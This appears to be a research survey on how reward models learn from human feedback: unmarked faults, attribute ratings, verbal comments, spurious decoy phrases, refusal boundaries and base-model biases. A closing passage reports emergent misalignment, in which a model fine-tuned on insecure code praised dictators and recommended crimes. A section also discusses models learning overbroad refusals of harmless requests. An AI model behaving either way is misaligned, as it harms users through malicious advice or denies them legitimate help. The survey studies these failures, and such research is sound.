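CH-Wang and colleagues argue that their annotators didn't actively disagree. Nobody had to mark every fault, so an annotator may have left out many marks that they would have endorsed if asked. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, ran something close to this test on translations. Professional translators reviewed error marks without knowing whether they were their own, a colleague's or a program's. The ranges cover two language pairs:

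| | Own marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| New marks, relative to the earlier number | 30–41% | 55–59% |

The translators accepted most of their colleagues' marks and found many errors they had missed in their own earlier work, which supports the idea that people leave errors unmarked. But they accepted some marks out of deference, since they also kept 13–25% of the false marks that the researchers had planted on random words. If they kept the same share of the genuine marks they disagreed with, they endorsed about 56% of their colleagues' marks as they stood. The true figure may be lower, since a plausible but mistaken mark is harder to reject than a random one.

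A second look brought people's marks only slightly closer together. Riley and colleagues measured overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 if two sets of marks coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The score between separate groups of translators rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39. Other studies also found limited overlap. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report 0.51 for professional translators even when a single shared character counts as a match, and more agreement on major errors than on minor ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marking errors reached 0.28–0.34, and 0.11–0.20 when the type of error also had to match.

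Annotators using StepFun's tool had to keep correcting a response until it was acceptable, which made it harder to leave out faults. Four people corrected the same 21 image descriptions. When their first corrections were compared in pairs, they were at the same token in 31% of comparisons and at most four tokens apart in 44%, compared with 0.2% and 1.8% for random choices. When two people started in different places, the one who started later in the text had overlooked or accepted something that the other thought needed fixing.

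Some faults also have no particular location. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators tick reasons such as "too wordy", "too one-sided" and "lacks depth or useful detail". An annotator who thinks a response lacks detail still has to mark some passage, and another annotator with the same complaint may mark a different one. In the 2023 study, 75% of the answers left out information they should have included, so the researchers judged completeness for the whole answer. Similarly, two users who found the bus summary too long could both be right to highlight different paragraphs.

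So much of the disagreement about clear errors such as mistranslations probably comes from annotators overlooking them. This explanation is less convincing for chat responses, where many complaints concern taste or the response as a whole, and CH-Wang and colleagues didn't ask their annotators to review one another's highlights.

If people do leave out many faults, developers can't treat unmarked text as approved. Suppose the bus user highlights only the compliment and misses the wrong year. A reward model trained on such highlights would learn to give the sentence with the wrong year +1, and the translation method would make "2021" more likely if it came before the first highlight. A stepwise pair avoids this because "2021" appears in both versions. But the model is first fine-tuned on the final rewrites, and that would still teach it to write "2021" because nobody asked to change it.

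## Experiments in which people say what was wrong

Highlighting works poorly for faults that aren't in any one part of a response, such as excessive length. If the bus user had ticked "too long", or rated the summary's accuracy, length and tone separately, the developer would have learned which property was at fault.

### One output for each property

A reward model that learns from separate ratings has several outputs. The network turns the prompt and the response into a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, and each attribute $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ for turning that list into a predicted rating. If $r_k$ is the rating a person gave, training minimizes the average of

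$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( w_k \cdot f(x,y) - r_k \big)^2$$

In HelpSteer2, a dataset of this kind, people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Suppose people rate two summaries of the bus report out of 5, with a high mark for length meaning that the length is right:

| | Accuracy | Length | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, wrong year | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
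| 350 words, right year | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

A reward model trained only on total scores would rate these summaries equally, although one has a wrong date and the other is too long. A model with a separate output for each kind of fault would distinguish them.

However, the usual training algorithms need one number per response, so the developer has to combine the outputs again, typically as a weighted sum. With equal weights, the summaries tie. If accuracy counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the long summary scores 4.2 and the short one 3.0. If length counts for 60%, the short one scores higher by the same margin. The combined number then applies to every token of the response, as before. The ratings can give the reward model more information, but they don't identify which words the policy should change.

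When each of two responses is better on some criteria, choosing a winner requires weighting the criteria, and automated judges often do this without saying so. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six language models exact results on five criteria and told them not to name a winner if each response was better on at least one criterion. The models got every clear case right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But a model can't work out by reasoning which weights to use if nobody has specified them. When the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44% of conflicts, and in two thirds of those cases it didn't state what trade-off it had made.

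People also weigh the same properties differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed that one response was warmer and the other more direct, but three preferred the warmer one overall and four the more direct one. Even perfectly accurate scores for warmth and directness wouldn't have predicted which response a given person preferred. The warmer response was also cut off, which may have mattered to some of them.

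### Ratings and comparisons together

Ratings take more work to collect than plain comparisons, so there are fewer of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on both. It has a single-score output that learns from comparisons and several attribute outputs that learn from ratings, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

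$$-\log \sigma\big(w_S \cdot [f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)]\big) \;+\; \sum_{k} \big(w_k \cdot f(x',y') - r_k\big)^2$$

The rated response $y'$ doesn't have to come from the comparison data. Both losses change the shared representation $f$, so each kind of data can improve the outputs that learn from the other. After training, a developer can use the single score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of that score and that mean. The developer can also use a small *gating network*, which learns from comparisons how to weight the attributes. A plain mean can be a poor choice, because in HelpSteer2 it would count extra verbosity as an improvement.

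The researchers tested the outputs on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. With Gemma-2B as the network, the percentages correct were:

| Training data | Single score, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Attribute mean, trained alone | Attribute mean, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
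| 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

With the larger Mistral-7B and the smaller datasets, joint training raised the attribute mean's result from 66.0 to 79.9.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of naming properties, because the joint networks were trained on both datasets and the others on only one. More than half of the single score's gain in the first row came from safety questions, although HelpSteer2 has no safety rating. A second experiment was better controlled, because it used ratings only for responses already in the comparison data. The researchers then trained policies on prompts from a different source and scored the results with a larger reward model trained on human preferences. Policies trained with the joint network's single score did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, so the ratings themselves seem to have helped.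 Averaging in the attribute scores added little, which suggests that the ratings helped mainly by improving the shared representation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high single score guarantees a minimum for the mean of the attribute scores. But responses with opposite faults can have the same mean, as both summaries in the example do, at 3.67.

### Ratings that repeat the verdict

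Separate ratings help only if they contain more than the person's overall opinion. Researchers can study this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that annotators judged separately which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. They also recorded which response they preferred and how strongly. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

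Pan and colleagues used a rule to predict each annotator's overall choice from the three judgments. The rule predicts a winner only if one response is better on at least one property and worse on none. They tested it on the same 2,707 choices with two sets of judgments. With the annotator's own judgments, the prediction was wrong 16 times (0.6%). With the average judgments of the other three annotators, it was wrong 780 times (28.8%). Using one other annotator's judgments instead of the average gave a similar gap.

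One explanation is that people choose by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness but disagree about which response has more of each. Another is that they form an overall opinion first and then rate their favorite higher on everything. The study can't distinguish between these. In a second dataset, HUMAINE, people compared responses on four broad criteria, and in 78% of 30,425 comparisons one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the four judgments were independent, with wins, losses and ties equally likely, this would happen only 37% of the time. Good responses may just be good in several ways. But if a user who dislikes the bus summary's length also marks down its accuracy, a reward model could learn something false about dates.

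*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people's ratings of a response's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of its overall quality. It also reports that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. In a sample of these disagreements, verbosity played a part in 38%, format in 20% and errors in 14%. MultiPref's annotators judged three properties, which did not include verbosity or format, so an annotator who cared about length could only call the shorter response more helpful or leave the reason out. This may partly explain why one person's judgments predict another's choices so poorly.

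When an annotator's judgments conflict, a developer can estimate how that person weighs them. Pan and colleagues inferred weights from up to four of each annotator's earlier choices between responses with opposite strengths, then used the weights to predict choices in another 110 comparisons. In the 106 where the annotator had a preference, the prediction was wrong 16 times, or 15%. People make these trade-offs consistently enough for the predictions to be useful, but their choices are much harder to predict than when every judgment favors the same response.

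### Attributes that nobody rated

Existing comparisons may already contain information about separate properties. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to extract it from 550,000 preference pairs. They subtracted a reward model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, which gave a list of numbers for each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the direction in which these differences varied most, the direction at right angles to it that varied next most, and so on. In symbols, each direction $w$ solves

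$$\Sigma w = \lambda w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences and $\lambda$ is the variance along $w$. Each direction can score a response as $w \cdot f(x,y)$, like one output of a multi-attribute reward model, although nobody has rated the attribute.

The researchers tested the first 100 directions on pairs that other people had labeled for particular qualities. For a reward model based on Gemma-2B, the results were:

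| Quality | Ordinary single score | Best of 100 directions | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

The best direction for each quality was chosen on the same pairs used to measure its accuracy, and each quality had only slightly more than 80 pairs. If 100 directions made random predictions on 80 pairs, the best would get about 64% right. Luck can't explain the result for humor, though it may inflate all the figures. Direction 9 was the best for both humor and user-friendliness, so the directions don't match the labels one to one.

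The directions' names came from the labeled test pairs, because PCA returns only lists of numbers. The directions also depend on what varies in the data. If almost every flattering summary is also long, flattery and length will probably end up in the same direction. To adapt to a new user, the researchers give more weight to the directions that best predict a few of that user's choices. A developer could do this without knowing what any direction means, but then couldn't show the user a list of inferred preferences to correct.

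In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) chose 19 named attributes, including verbosity, sarcasm, empathy and tradition. A large model rewrote Reddit comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the rest the same, and small models learned from these rewrites to recognize each attribute. A preference model then learned how much attention to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments would get more net votes.

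Across 45 Reddit communities, the trained model predicted correctly 84.9% of the time when it used the attributes, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. The 46.6% improvement that the paper reports is relative to GPT-4o's score, but GPT-4o was not trained on the communities' votes. Without the attributes, the trained model still reached 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 percentage points. They helped more in a humor community, where nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%.

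The attention weights look plausible, since verbosity ranks highest in a community where people answer history questions and sarcasm ranks highest in one about malicious compliance. But the correlation between verbosity and votes in the history community was only 0.12, and long answers there may do well because they are carefully researched. Li, Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that their list of attributes is incomplete and that nobody checked the learned attributes against human ratings. The list doesn't include factual accuracy, so a model like this would have no attribute that covers the wrong year in the bus summary.

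### Naming preferences so that people can correct them

Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model produce the list of attributes. Their method, *weights to words*, works in five steps:

1. It draws pairs of options from a collection, such as films, and includes both similar and very different pairs.
2. A language model writes several reasons for choosing each option.
3. A language model groups these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as an example of the low end and *The Color Purple* of the high end.
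4. A language model judges which of two options has more of each quality, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction $v_k$ that best predicts each dimension's scores from the options' *embeddings*, which are lists of 4,096 numbers that represent their text.

If a person makes 20 choices, those choices can't determine 4,096 separate weights, but they can give a rough estimate of 10. The method therefore describes the difference between two options by its values on the named dimensions and ignores everything else. If $u_t$ is the list of these values for choice $t$ and $y_t$ is 1 when the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, the person's weights $\theta$ are those that minimize

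$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\, u_t \cdot \theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, which summarizes what the person told the model about its inferences. Setting $\mu$ to 0 leaves out this feedback.

The researchers tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose. After each choice, the other two groups saw the model's inferences about three dimensions, such as how much they liked emotional films. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers measured accuracy by predicting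 each choice from the same person's other choices. The changes in percentage points were:

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback from keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback from the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. The feedback helped most after only a few choices, when the choices themselves provided the least information.

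Random directions are a weak comparison, so the researchers also tried the same number of PCA directions. The named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. So for films, much of the gain over random directions came from finding a good small set of directions. Naming them wasn't necessary for accuracy there, but people still need names to correct the model.

In the film group that kept or removed inferences, people clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback, although the feedback hadn't improved accuracy. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the profiles used settings fixed before the experiment and the accuracy figures used settings chosen afterwards. Still, a user's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it is right.

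Nobody has yet tested this on people's choices between chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues did produce 15 dimensions for such responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These dimensions captured 6.2% of the variance in the differences between embeddings, compared with 14.6% to 17.2% for dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible 15 directions would have captured about 43%. The dimensions for chatbot responses also overlapped more. Their average independence was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.83 for the dilemmas, films and wines.

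The researchers calculated the 6.2% from responses drawn at random from the whole collection, so some of the variance is probably about subject matter, which two answers to the same prompt would share. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the dimensions would predict choices. But without a test on people, it is unclear whether the gains for films and dilemmas would carry over.

### Comments in the user's own words

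A written comment can name a fault that a fixed list might leave out. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that turning comments into scores discards this information. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8.

They train the policy on the comments directly. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and the comment $c$ that the response received. The model reads the prompt and the comment and learns to make that response likely. With enough data, the result is

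$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the probability that the model wrote $y$, given that the response received comment $c$. At the time of use, the developer supplies a favorable comment, and the model writes the kind of response that would earn it.

Suppose 5% of the assistant's bus summaries are both accurate and short. Users call these "accurate and short" 90% of the time, and say the same of other summaries 10% of the time. When the model is given that comment in advance, the share of summaries that are accurate and short rises to

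$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

Luo, Liu and colleagues then have the model write new responses conditioned on favorable comments. They collect feedback on these responses and train the model again. In the example, a second round would raise the share to 81%.

The researchers hope that a model can also combine lessons from mixed comments. After seeing many summaries described as "accurate but long" and others as "short but wrong", it might learn to write one that is accurate and short. They compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen such a picture. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat strong methods that use scores, including GRPO.

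The comment still applies to the whole response. If a user writes "the date is wrong", nothing in the training objective connects the comment to "2021". The model has to connect them using what it has already learned about language, which should be easy for a date and harder for "this feels off". A comment also leaves unclear how broadly the lesson applies.

Explaining why a fault matters could help with that. If the model learned that readers use the summary to decide what the council should do next, it would have a reason to check costs as well as dates. In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and wrote that it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. Those reasons come from the developer, while a user who rejects a response gives reasons for one particular choice.

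### Whether people know their own reasons

A developer who asks users why they rejected a response assumes they can give their real reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on quality, and none of them mentioned position.

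*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who compare AI responses notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons. After four of these, the next page showed the response they had not chosen, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

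So people can give a confident reason for a choice they didn't make. But the experiment doesn't show how often their reasons are wrong when nobody has deceived them. Some justifications matched the response the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though they didn't challenge most of them. The participants may not have cared much about these choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

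*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Its five studies had 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which made accurate reports easier, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. In the remaining studies that tested introspection, observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy, yet described that person's weights less accurately than the person had.

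Only 40% of participants seemed to weigh all the attributes and add them up. The others took shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute. For them, a weighted sum of attribute scores would be the wrong model even if every rating and weight were accurate.

Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes and asked about a pattern across 100 choices, while Wu asked for a free explanation of one choice. The bus user's situation is closer to Wu's study. Offering the user a menu of reasons would make it more like the Morris study, but only if the menu included the real reason, and the user would still be explaining a single rejection.

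A developer can check a stated reason by acting on it. If the user says the summary was too long, the assistant could offer a 100-word version that keeps the other faults, the compliment and the wrong year. If the user accepts it, shortening the summary was enough to change the verdict, whether or not the user had noticed those faults. If the user rejects it too, length can't have been the only problem.

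## What models learn when a rejection has several possible reasons

Offering the bus user a shorter summary tests one explanation of the rejection. Researchers can test a model similarly by training it on verdicts that fit two explanations, then giving it cases where the explanations predict different verdicts. Its choices on those cases show which rule it learned.

### Two rules that fit every verdict

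Suppose a researcher trains a reward model on a thousand pairs of summaries. In every pair, the rejected summary has 350 words and a wrong year, and the chosen one has 100 words and the right year. "Be brief" and "check dates" both explain every verdict, so the researcher has created contrastive underdetermination on purpose. If the reward model subtracts 2 points in total for the two faults, it predicts the training verdicts equally well however the points divide. New pairs can reveal the division:

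| Chance that the model prefers | If it learned "be brief" | If it learned "check dates" | If it learned half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong over long and right | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Short and right over long and right | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| Short and right over short and wrong | 50% | 88% | 73% |

A model that ignores both length and dates would also score 50% on the first test, so the other two tests are needed to distinguish it from a model that learned half of each rule.

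The design also needs a control, a second reward model trained on pairs that differ only in the year. A reward model that can't compare a year with the town's report will learn "be brief" because length is the only difference it can detect. If the second model learns to spot wrong years, the first could have learned "check dates" too. Reward models suit this test better than policies because they only score text. In a policy trained with DPO, likelihood displacement could change what the model writes for reasons unrelated to either rule.

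*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a clean example from grammar, describing 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. A model could do this by moving the first helping verb to the front, or by moving the main clause's helping verb. Both rules turn "The dog has barked" into "Has the dog barked?", and they gave the same question for every training sentence. For "The dog that has barked is sleeping", the first rule gives "Has the dog that barked is sleeping?" and the second gives "Is the dog that has barked sleeping?" All 79 models mastered the training sentences, but they behaved differently from one another on sentences where the two rules give different questions.

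In a parallel experiment with strings of brackets, some models checked only whether there were as many closing brackets as opening ones, others checked whether the brackets nested properly, and a third group used a different shortcut. These models learned from correct answers rather than verdicts, but they show that a model can fit its training data perfectly without the data determining which rule it learns.

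### Qualities that usually go together

In real preference data, two qualities more often overlap than coincide completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, varied the overlap. They took responses from UltraFeedback that had scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness ($z_1$) and for following instructions ($z_2$), and generated the verdicts from a known rule:

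$$r = \tfrac{1}{4} z_1 + \tfrac{3}{4} z_2$$

The reward models saw the texts and the verdicts but not the scores. The researchers then tested them on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs from a set where the two qualities tended to move in opposite directions:

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on the same kind of pairs | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
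| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

To see why accuracy falls, suppose one response scores 2 for truthfulness and 4 for following instructions, and another has the scores reversed. The true rule gives them 3.5 and 2.5. A reward model that weights the two qualities equally would give both a 3. That mistake rarely matters when the two scores rise and fall together, so training on such responses does little to correct it.

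The conflicting pairs were somewhat harder even with no correlation in training, when accuracy was 4.8 points lower on them. At a correlation of 0.9 the gap was 9.8 points, so the correlation accounts for about half of it. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of pairs would hardly have noticed the problem, because accuracy on those fell by less than two points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers who use the dataset face.

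In the experiment, the reward models learned a poorer rule when the qualities overlapped, but the results don't show which quality they overweighted. To find out, researchers need to plant a feature that they know is irrelevant.

### A stock phrase as a decoy

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. People had made their choices before the phrase was added, so it can't have been a reason for any of them.

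The phrase still predicted the verdicts well. If the researchers added it to each response independently, 68% of the training pairs had it on only one side, and in 94% of those it was on the chosen response. A reward model that picked the response with the phrase and guessed in the remaining pairs would have been right 80% of the time. Judged only by the training verdicts, that rule was better than what an ordinary reward model learned from the original data, which got 70.6% right on new pairs.

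For the test, the researchers added the phrase to chosen and rejected responses at the same rate of 30%, which made it useless. They compared an ordinary reward model with their own method, CausalRM, and two earlier ones:

| Reward model | Same dataset, no phrase | Same dataset, planted phrase | Other datasets, no phrase | Other datasets, planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
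| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 62.3% | 61.2% |

The ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, which is about as much as the phrase could cause. If the phrase appeared independently in each test response, 42% of the pairs had it in only one response. If the model had judged all of those pairs by the phrase and the rest as accurately as before, its accuracy would have been about 62%, slightly higher than the actual 59.2%. So the model probably relied on the phrase in almost every pair where only one response had it, and may also have learned less about the content.

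Before training the reward models, the researchers taught the underlying language model to open 80% of its own messages with the phrase, which makes the phrase look more tempting than it might otherwise be. The results don't show how much of the damage came from this earlier training and how much from the preference data.

CausalRM splits the network's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A separate predictor guesses the verdict from the second part, and training changes the representation to make those guesses fail. It isn't obvious why this should remove the phrase, because the phrase helps to predict verdicts, so this pressure alone would push it out of the second part and perhaps into the first. Much of the benefit may come from another component, which limits how much information the first part can carry. InfoRM has a similar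 limit without the split, and it lost only 4.0 points.

No method could have learned from these verdicts alone that the phrase was irrelevant. The data could have looked the same if people had liked the phrase, and then a reward model that ignored it would have been wrong. CausalRM correctly treated the phrase as irrelevant, but it did so because of its built-in tendencies, which might suit another dataset less well.

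Resisting one decoy also doesn't guarantee a good reward model. InfoRM was second best at resisting the phrase, but training a policy with it on math problems lowered the share of correct answers from 66.9% to 48.0%. Training with CausalRM instead raised the share to 74.0%.

### Adding pairs that rule out an explanation

A developer can also add training pairs on which the competing rules disagree. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For the bus report, it might take a correct summary and change only the year. The developer would then use the original as the chosen response and the altered copy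 as the rejected one.

Another set of pairs teaches the reward model what to ignore. Crome takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and calls the result a tie. Two summaries of the bus report, one long and one short, might appear under a question about poaching eggs. Neither helps with eggs, so neither should score higher. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

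$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

When people prefer each of two responses equally often, the average pairwise logistic loss is smallest, at 0.69, if the reward model scores them equally. It rises to 1.13 if the scores differ by 2 points. A reward model that always favors short text will repeatedly incur a higher loss on such pairs when the responses differ in length.

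The ties don't completely rule out "be brief", since a network could learn that brevity matters only when an answer is relevant. For the bus user, who asked for something short, that lesson would be correct.

The researchers also tried more direct neutral pairs. In one version, the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the rewrite and the chosen answer then counted as a tie. Such rewrites are never exact, because changing the content tends to change the style too. All the versions with neutral pairs were more robust than one that used only the quality-changing pairs.

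Srivastava and colleagues measured robustness with reWordBench, which alters test items without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome was up to 9.1 points more accurate than its competitors and did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. On the unaltered test (RewardBench), a Bradley–Terry model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with an earlier method called RRM and 85.5% with Crome. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, though, RRM beat Crome in three of six comparisons.

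Crome still left much of the fragility in place. In one setting, its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench in relative terms, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Crome's advantage also depends on the language model that lists the qualities, because that model adds information the human verdicts didn't contain. The model didn't need to be a strong one. When the openly available Gemma-3-27B listed the qualities, Crome's accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

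### Learning when to refuse

When people reject a harmful answer, the rejection fits several rules about what to refuse. Suppose they reject an answer that explains how to pick a neighbor's lock. The model could learn to refuse help with burglary, any question about locks, or whatever sounds risky. Under either of the last two rules, it would also refuse to help someone who is locked out of their own house. Separating these rules requires data with harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, and both an answer and a refusal for each request.

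*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a set of 465 preference pairs. Most favor a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, and a smaller group favors a justified refusal over a harmful answer. Together they contradict both the rules "always refuse" and "always comply", although they don't cover every combination. The labels depend partly on how a language model classified each request. With a different model for this step, 409 labels stayed the same, 46 flipped and 10 pairs lost their label.

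Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when the training data lacks some combinations of goal and request type. In Anthropic's dataset, the people who judged helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness wrote requests meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used a version with simulated verdicts for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgments of answers to ordinary requests, and told each reward model which goal to judge by. When each goal had appeared in training only with its own kind of request, all three model designs scored below 55% on the swapped combinations, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the training data included some swapped cases.

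Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write several answers to each request and used different reward models, including Crome, to pick the best. Fewer harmful requests succeeded with Crome than with the other reward models, while the refusal rate on harmless requests was similar. This suggests that well-chosen pairs can teach a reward model to recognize harm without teaching it to favor refusals in general. The test covered only choosing among finished answers, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from the same scores.

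### What the starting model contributes

When human verdicts leave a question open, the language model a reward model is built on can determine what the reward model learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten reward models, those based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The underlying language models had the same leanings before they were trained as reward models.

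The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, identical apart from the starting model. The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank early in training and then leveled off. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to make that difference small, and that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Ordinary preference data presumably contain few judgments about love and freedom, so training on them does little to change the starting model's leanings on those subjects. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect, in which reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on.

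Developers can also shape these leanings deliberately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking affordable things or from liking American things. Before the fine-tuning, they trained one copy on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The conversations also contributed, since copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

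This comes closer to the ideal design than the other experiments with large language models, because the examples are identical and the two rules make different predictions on topics unrelated to cheese. But the models learned by imitating an assistant's responses, and none of the responses were rejected. It is also unclear how well such effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior. Those documents didn't explain the examples the model later learned from, so the two results may be compatible.

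### Narrow examples that teach a broad trait

The possible rules behind a set of examples can also differ in breadth. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to imitate 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

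The flawed code fits both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model behaved partly as if it had learned the second. Betley and colleagues call such results "weird generalizations". Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that they look strange because nothing in the training procedure limits a model to inferences that people would find reasonable.

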